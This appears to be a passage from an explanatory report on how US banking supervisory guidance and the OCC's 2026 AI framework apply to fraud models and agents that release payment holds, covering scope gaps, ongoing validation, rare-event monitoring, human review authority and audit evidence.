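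Outcomes analysis compares a fraud model's predictions with what happened, but a bank cannot see whether a payment it blocked would have been fraudulent. Releasing some flagged payments at random or checking the customer's identity would supply the comparison.

The guidance covers little of the work described here. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Of the three designs for a held payout, it would cover the scoring model but not F-12 in a rule engine or an agent that reads the policy. Under the guidance, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever is excluded. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic models.

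The OCC's November framework fills part of this gap. It directs examiners to consider the consequences of a failure before the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). An agent that applies F-12 therefore falls within the scope of their review, even though the rule is one line of arithmetic. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may get closer attention.

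The framework goes further than the April guidance on testing in two respects. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the framework's warning that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a vendor can change the model. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For example, an agent that correctly clears 99.8% of alerts performs very well on average, but the other 0.2% may involve sanctioned customers.

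The framework also addresses human oversight. National Law Review reports that reviewers may need the information, time and authority to reject an action, and that large volumes of approvals can weaken their oversight. The article advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including inputs, tool calls, approvals and overrides. It does not mention a minimum sample size or an acceptable error rate, and the OCC says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A bank therefore has to decide how many undisputed decisions to check and how many errors to tolerate before changing a rule.
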